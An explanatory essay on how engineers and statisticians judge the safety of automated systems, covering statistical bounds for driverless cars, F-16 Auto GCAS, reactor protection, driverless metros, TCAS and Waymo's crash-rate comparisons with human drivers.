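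The odds that the car meets its goal are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, the chance of causing no deaths is 99.3 per cent for a car that meets the goal and 47 per cent for a car at the human rate. The ratio of these chances is about 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough.

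That is a quarter of RAND's figure, but the road test adds little confidence. A car no safer than a human driver would pass it almost half the time, so a pass only reduces the assessor's doubt from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The next table shows how much the result depends on the assessor's initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from their formula.

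| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The argument then depends on justifying the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They are considering cars with a simple backup that brings them to a safe stop and does not rely on machine learning. This approach seems reasonable for a backup with many predecessors, but it is much harder to defend for the driving software itself, which has few.

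The method can also require more miles than ordinary statistics. If the cars have caused 43 deaths, an assessor with the same beliefs needs about 79 billion miles to support a claim that their death rate is 20 per cent below human drivers', compared with RAND's 5 billion. No number of miles will support a claim that the rate is better than the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below it.

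Pessimism isn't always safe, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in later calculations, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". In an invented example, a railway's old brake valve fails once in 200 demands. A new valve has passed all 300 of its tests, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one in 100. An engineer who treats that bound as the valve's actual failure rate will keep the old valve, even though a valve as bad as the old one would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests.

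Zhao and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. The prior in their example is the most pessimistic one for judging whether the car is safer than a person, but it is far too optimistic for predicting the average number of deaths. It puts the doubtful 10 per cent only just above the human rate, when the real rate could be much higher. An assessor has to work out a new worst case for each question, because reusing an old one always makes the result too optimistic.

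### What the failure records leave out

All these calculations need a count of failures, but a count alone may not be enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A company's log might record which kind of failure occurred, or only that the monitor failed.

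The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. If it fails once after an assessor has reached 95 per cent confidence in it, how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence?

A conservative calculation gives a finite number if the log doesn't record the type of failure, but the same beliefs can imply that no number is enough if it does. The assessor assumed only that even a good monitor fails occasionally, without saying in which way, so a good monitor might almost never miss a danger and make only the other kind of mistake. Then one missed danger would be overwhelming evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. When the type is unknown, the failure could be the kind that good monitors make, so it is weaker evidence against this one.

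If an assessor has evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate, the answer is no longer infinite, but it can still be very large. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, it is about 10¹³ further decisions, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from the less detailed log. For a log that doesn't record types, they advise repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

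These mathematical results use deliberately extreme priors, invented logs and illustrative targets, so they don't show that any real car's record is misleading. They do give companies a good reason to record the type of each failure from the start, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that each decision is an independent trial. A car may drive for weeks in easy conditions, so its monitor's successes come in long runs that are weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes. An assessor who allows for this possibility at first grows more confident as the successes accumulate. In the worst case, that confidence eventually falls, because an extremely long run of successes begins to seem more like a sign of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

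### Changed software and changed conditions

On a strict reading, a test covers only the version of the software that was tested. Changing one line can add a fault anywhere that depends on that line, so the count of failure-free miles goes back to zero. A fleet that drove 20 million miles a month and got new software every two months would cover 40 million miles with each version. Even with no deaths, that would give an upper bound of 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles. This bound is about seven times the human rate, and it would not improve however many years the fleet drove.

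This is too strict for most updates, since developers usually change a small part of the program and have good reasons to think that the rest works as before. Zhao and colleagues show how the miles a new version needs depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 per cent confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old record counts in full and no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million.

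The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed, even though the old version started with no driving record. This is because the assessor was already 90 per cent confident that the old version met the engineering goal. For the new version, the assessor has replaced that belief with the weaker one that it is probably no worse than the old. If the original reasons for confidence still apply, the assessor should state them again.

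New conditions can weaken the evidence even if the software doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for a car that moves to another city. In an invented example, a braking program fails once in a million stops on clear rails and once in 1,000 on icy ones. On a line where one stop in 1,000 is icy, it fails about twice in a million stops overall. On a colder line, where one in 100 is icy, it fails about 11 times in a million. The record from the milder line therefore makes the program look more than five times safer than it will be on the colder one.

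### Scale, simulation and proof

Some of these obstacles shrink when a system is common enough. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cover RAND's 275 million miles in ten days. But by then the public is already sharing the road with them, so the evidence comes too late to decide whether to allow them. A compromise is to release a few cars at first and add more only as the record supports it. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that provides a statistical method for doing this. At each stage, the miles already driven without failure set a limit on the risk over the next stretch of driving, which in turn limits how far the company can expand. This reduces the harm a bad system can do before anyone finds out, but every significant update makes it less certain how much of the earlier record still applies.

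Simulation can provide driving experience before release. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on real roads. More importantly, engineers can skip the uneventful miles in simulation. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure). If the software handles 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ crashes per cut-in, or 10⁻⁹ per mile. Showing the same through ordinary driving would take 3 billion miles without such a crash.

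That figure covers only crashes from cut-ins, and it depends on the simulated drivers behaving like real ones. A simulator that doesn't model sliding wheels will never produce an accident caused by them, however long it runs. Engineers can check a simulator against real events, but they have the fewest of these for the rare situations that make simulation attractive.

In a formal proof, engineers show mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of, say, 30,000. For a small braking program, they might prove that it never releases the brakes while the measured speed is above the limit. No amount of testing could establish that as firmly. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers could not yet prove the design of learned driving software correct. A simple backup that stops the car is a more promising candidate. Proving that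 backup correct could justify much of the 90 per cent confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method needs.

The proof applies to the rule as the engineers wrote it. It would not stop sliding wheels from giving the program a false speed.

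## Where automatic control has made systems safer

A simple backup that takes over only in an emergency is easier to test than the controller it backs up. Fighter aircraft, reactors and airliners have such backups. Driverless metros go further and remove the operator.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then started the recovery, as the cockpit video showed. The aircraft rolled upright and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). At first, the instructor did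 not know whether the student had woken up, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

Pilots often die because they accidentally fly a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts an escape path. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details*, this is the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up, rather than an extension of its current flight path. The software compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. When the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, its only manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

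In an invented example, an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to roll level. It sinks 100 metres during the roll. The pull-up then follows roughly part of a circle with radius

r = v² / (g(n − 1))

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *n* is the pull in g, here 5. That makes the radius about 1,020 metres. Levelling out from a dive at angle *θ* takes r(1 − cos θ) of height, which is 137 metres at 30 degrees. The escape therefore has to begin at least 237 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, the same sum gives about 680 metres, so an alarm set at one fixed height would come too late in the steep dive or far too early in the shallow one.

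A system that intervenes too early is a nuisance, especially to pilots who fly low on purpose. To find out how long it could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that, based on these tests, an intervention counts as nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then. In the 30-degree dive, this means intervening between 237 and about 387 metres.

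The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not act if it detects a failure in equipment it relies on, or during landing or refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer or turn the system off. A design that intervened more readily could have saved fewer people, because pilots might have turned it off. One pilot in a study of the system's development thought a single false pull-up would probably make them do so.

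The Air Force finished its tests in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, Airman Magazine reports. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure probability for recoveries like those in the tests is about one in 560. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. This lower figure is consistent with the test results, since a crash can also happen because the system never begins a recovery.

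Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as a minimum, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a NEWSru.co.il report on Israel's purchase of the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older total. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

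Some of these pilots might have survived anyway. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot without the system who passed out at 20,000 feet in December 2025 and came round at about 6,000, after another pilot had called him repeatedly. The student in Arizona was also waking up as Auto GCAS began to pull, and Lockheed Martin says he pulled harder himself. But the system waits so long to act that a pilot who has done nothing by then has very little time left. That makes this count of rescues more convincing than Holbrook's count of managed malfunctions. Auto GCAS also records every intervention, so investigators can examine each one.

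The count of 13 saved pilots doesn't show how much the system reduced the accident rate. To measure that, analysts would need to compare ground collisions per flying hour with and without the system, including any crashes it failed to prevent. Flying hours also mattered when the pilot and physician Pete Mapes reviewed the programme in 2003, after the Air Force had halted it in the 1990s. The study he had received left them out, and once he added them, he could show that most deaths in fighters came from neither combat nor mechanical failure.

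The limits of Auto GCAS are fairly clear. Taiwan lost an F-16 at night on 6 January 2026, after the pilot reported a mission computer fault that stopped him seeing his height. The jet did not have Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the older jets' analogue controls had made the system difficult to install. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the loss on its absence, telling NOWnews that Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

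The single escape manoeuvre also suits an agile fighter better than a heavy aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues note that designs for cargo aircraft consider three or more. The US Navy is about to fit Auto GCAS to its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 fighters, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler kind of intervention on a modified F-16. Their software mixes the pilot's command with a safe one, and gives the safe one more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. Fourteen tests are too few to show that the system is reliable, though, since one that failed 19 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

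### Automatic protection of reactors

When measurements such as pressure or temperature pass set limits, a reactor's protection system automatically drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction, and starts emergency cooling. The cooling is needed because just after a shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of the heat it produces at full power.

A single faulty sensor should neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. Designers therefore often use four measuring channels and shut the reactor down when any two of them call for it. If each channel misses one demand in 100, independently of the others (an invented figure), the system as a whole misses a demand only when at least three channels fail together:

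4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is four times in a million. The calculation leaves out faults that the channels share and faults in the equipment they all command. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic signal arrived, but both circuit breakers that should have released the rods failed to open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The breakers had failed in the same way three days before, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown at almost the same moment.

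People are much less reliable when they have to work out what is happening before they act. In the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate that the chance a control-room crew still hasn't diagnosed an unusual event is one in 10 after 10 minutes, one in 100 after 20 and one in 1,000 after 30. These figures rest largely on expert judgement, but few engineers would dispute that a crew is more likely to diagnose an event when it has more time.

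The 30-minute rule follows from this reasoning. The accident analysis for the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor of French and German design, may not assume any action from the control room in the first 30 minutes after the first significant alarm, or any action elsewhere in the plant in the first hour, so automatic systems must be sufficient until then. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, instead varies the minimum time with the kind of event, and Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to go 72 hours without operators or outside power by relying on gravity and natural circulation.

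The rule limits what a design may require of operators, but operators can still act. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they acted within five minutes.

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

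About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were instead watching the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps its pressure steady. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So they shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

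The level was misleading because steam from water boiling elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the pressuriser, which looked full while the reactor was losing coolant. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core eventually melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

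More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and no instrument showed the water level in the reactor itself. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island. It would therefore be unfair to blame carelessness. Operators should still be able to stop an automatic system in some cases, since emergency pumps can start when nothing is wrong, and it was a person who closed the second valve. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar plants to keep the injection running until the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point, or until other cooling had taken over. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they now had to check a measurement that would have revealed the problem.

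### Driverless metros

Metro trains can be fully automated. The rail industry classifies them by four grades of automation (GoA), all of which include automatic protection against excessive speed and running through stop signals.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
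| GoA 3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic systems and control room |

Much of the safety benefit of train automation comes at GoA 1, where a driver operates the train and an automatic system enforces speed limits. In 1975, a London Underground train ran into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate and 43 people died. Another 43 died in Valencia in 2006, when a train took a bend at about twice the speed limit. Automatic enforcement could have prevented both accidents.

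At GoA 4, other safeguards also have to cover the hazards a driver would watch for. Platform doors keep people off the track at stations, and some trains have a bar at the front that stops them if it hits an obstacle. Nuremberg has driverless lines without platform doors and uses sensors to detect people on the track beside the platform. Cameras and intercoms connect passengers to a control room, where staff can hold trains or send someone to help. When it is unclear whether a train can safely continue, the system usually stops it. A fire in a tunnel is an exception, because it is normally better for the train to reach the next station, where people can get out.

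Paris showed that a city can convert an old and very busy line to driverless trains. Line 1 opened in 1900. Engineers first fitted platform doors at all 25 stations, working mostly at night. The first driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the track with driven ones until the conversion was complete in December 2012, so the signalling had to keep a mix of both kinds of train safely spaced for over a year.

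Driverless metros have had few serious accidents since the first lines opened in the early 1980s. One of the worst was in Osaka in 1993, when a train ran through its terminus into the buffers and injured more than 200 people. This record is encouraging but weak evidence that removing the driver made the lines safer, because fatal train accidents are so rare on modern metros. If a metro with drivers had one such accident every 500 million train-kilometres and a driverless line covered 10 million a year (both figures are invented), then by the rule of three the driverless line would need 150 years without a fatal train accident to show that it was no worse.

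The best comparative data concern the platform doors. Chung and colleagues (2016) compared suicides at Seoul metro stations before and after the city installed them, and estimated that the doors cut the number by 89 per cent. Most of those stations served trains with drivers, so a city can get most of this benefit without automating its trains. Comparing a new driverless line with an old line without doors would therefore overstate the software's effect by including that of the doors.

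The comparison can also miss that drivers are no longer there to prevent some accidents. In May 2023, part of a construction crane fell onto an elevated line in Taichung, Taiwan, just beyond a station. An automatically controlled train left the platform on schedule and hit it, killing a passenger. A driver looking at the track ahead might well have stayed in the station. But one accident doesn't show that driverless lines are more dangerous overall.

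### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a backup for air traffic control. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, then divides that distance by the closing speed to get the time left before they meet. Two jets 17.5 kilometres apart, flying straight at each other at 250 metres per second each, would meet in 35 seconds.

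At cruising height, TCAS first alerts the crew to the other aircraft when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. It chooses between the two by calculating how much vertical separation each would produce if the pilot responded within five seconds and then changed height at 1,500 feet a minute. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one instruction is to climb and the other to descend. In most aircraft, the pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

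In the 30 seconds left after the pilots respond, each aircraft can change height by about 750 feet. They gain about 1,500 feet of vertical separation if one climbs and the other descends, but none if both descend at the same rate.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and his main telephone line and part of his conflict warning system were out of service for maintenance. He noticed the problem late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he instructed the Tupolev to descend, but the Boeing descended as well.

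Seven seconds later, TCAS advisories sounded in both cockpits, directing the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but the controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his instruction to descend, and they continued down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

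In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not instruct that aircraft to change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later made the software better at reversing its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way, and some Airbus aircraft can now fly the advised manoeuvre automatically.

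Überlingen appears to be the only collision between two airliners that both had working TCAS. That is an impressive record for equipment that the United States has required on large airliners since the end of 1993, although better radar and air traffic control have also helped. TCAS depends on the other aircraft having a working transponder. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting collided with a Gol airliner over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the airliner. TCAS also does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airliner's crew had received only a traffic alert.

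### The conditions for success

These systems suggest six conditions for a safe handover, but they do not all meet each one equally well.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Reactor protection | Driverless metro | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One manoeuvre | Shut down and cool | Wider, but on a closed track | Climb or descend |
| Measurable hazard | Height above mapped ground | Mostly | Trains and speed, but not every obstacle | Only with a working transponder |
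| Safe state or recovery | Climb away | Shutdown with continued cooling | Usually a stop | Vertical separation |
| Need for speed | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Seldom | Under a minute |
| Independence from the main controller | Partial | Strong | Protection separate from driving | Strong, except for transponders |
| Clear rule on who prevails | Pilot can override | Unclear in 1979 | Yes | Unclear until 2003 |

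A narrow task seems almost essential for automatic control to make a system safer. Engineers can narrow the task by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a metro train behind platform doors has far fewer situations to handle than a tram in a street.

The automation's instruments have to be able to measure the hazard. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded to falling pressure, which was a good sign of a leak, while the operators relied on a water level reading that no longer indicated what they thought it did. In Taichung, by contrast, a person could have seen the crane, but the automation had no means of detecting it.

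All four systems can reach a safe state, but that state is safe only for a while or under certain conditions. For example, an aircraft that has climbed away from the ground still needs a conscious pilot.

The need for a fast response is the least essential of the conditions under which automation improves safety. It explains why an automatic recovery can save an unconscious pilot when a radio call would come too late, but a metro driver normally has plenty of time to brake. On a metro, automation helps mainly by enforcing the limit on every journey, including those when the driver is ill or distracted.

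A backup needs independent data as well as independent software. Auto GCAS's response doesn't depend on why the pilot has stopped flying properly, so it can help even when nobody foresaw the cause, but it can't help if the fault that confuses the pilot also removes the data it needs. A separate backup also adds parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one when a simple main controller would do the job and engineers could test it thoroughly.

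Two independent controllers will sometimes disagree, so they need a rule for which one prevails. The rule doesn't have to favour the machine. A conscious F-16 pilot may know that the stored map is wrong or that the aircraft is damaged, and can safely make the final decision because no other aircraft depends on the manoeuvre. TCAS needs a much stricter rule because it works only if each crew can count on the other to follow its advisory. The instruction issued after Three Mile Island falls between the two, since it let operators stop the cooling, but only when a measurement supported doing so.

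Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee safety. They come from systems that mostly worked, and a fair test would also count systems that met them and failed. Yokohama's driverless Kanazawa Seaside Line met most of the conditions, but in 2019 one of its trains set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers. Washington's metro returned to manual driving after a fatal collision in 2009, when the automatic system failed to detect a stationary train.

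## What the crash rate of driverless cars shows and leaves out

Driving a taxi is a much broader task than driving a metro train, so driverless taxis are a harder test of whether software can replace a driver. Their safety is also easier to measure, because people crash cars often enough for researchers to tell whether the software crashes less often.

Waymo publishes the most detailed record. By June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

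| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The rates for serious injury or death imply that Waymo's cars had three such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, and that human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

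### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.

Police don't hear about every crash, so Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes using a NHTSA estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. It counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the benchmark by almost half. The estimate is national and the true share may differ between cities, but the result doesn't depend much on the adjustment. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries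 and airbag deployments in this way.

The human crash rate varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles across its five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is higher in San Francisco.

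Waymo also has to count the same thing for its own cars as for human-driven ones. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so for human drivers it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If it counted crashes instead, its taxis would look almost twice as dangerous compared with human drivers as they are.

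Police records normally leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo leaves its cars out of its crash count when nothing touched them. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it can exclude crashes that a Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. The fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. The crash does not count towards Waymo's rate because nothing touched the Waymo, and it would have been left out anyway because the rate excludes freeways.

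### Which crashes become rarer

The gain is very uneven. The next table gives Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash over the full 271.3 million miles.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
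| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human benchmark but almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The software can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted these two kinds of crash separately for an earlier period. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

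Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes were stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The clearest exception was in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into the cause.

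Waymo wrote the crash reports on which that review relies, and the wording of such reports can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to analyse reports from all the driverless-car companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. When Jang used the points of contact instead, a driverless car was still much less likely than a human driver to be the one that hit the car in front.

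### Checks from outside Waymo

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They read driverless-car companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. This let them avoid guessing how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries.

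The judgement is subjective, but the choice of benchmark probably matters more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give human drivers a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the 6.71 that Waymo uses. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is presumably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy streets, while the IIHS figure averages over a wide urban area. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 76 per cent lower. Its rate for all police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent lower. The evidence seems to support a large reduction in injuries, but not an exact figure.

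Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, which complicates the comparison with human-driven cars because there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates the effect across all the companies. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was injured in 66 per cent of those involving human-driven vehicles, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars, and 44 per cent of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42 per cent of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

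Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole gain, but they may still explain part of the fall in injuries.

Safety can also be compared using liability insurance claims, which depend on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Against cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

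The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober, attentive person presumably crashes less often than average, so replacing that person with a driverless car would improve safety less. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a driverless car safe.

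Waymo's results also do not carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, and found a lower crash rate for Waymo but a significantly higher one for Cruise, its main rival at the time. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a rate. A count of crashes cannot replace a rate, because it also depends on how much the cars drive. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

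### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in the reports up to the end of 2024. News reports describe at least three since then:

- In January 2025, a car travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*.
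- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then ran him over and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).
- In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

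The Waymo is not at fault in any of these accounts, although the last two rely partly on the company's own statements. The best-known death in this field involved an Uber test car in 2018, but it is not comparable because a person was supervising the car.

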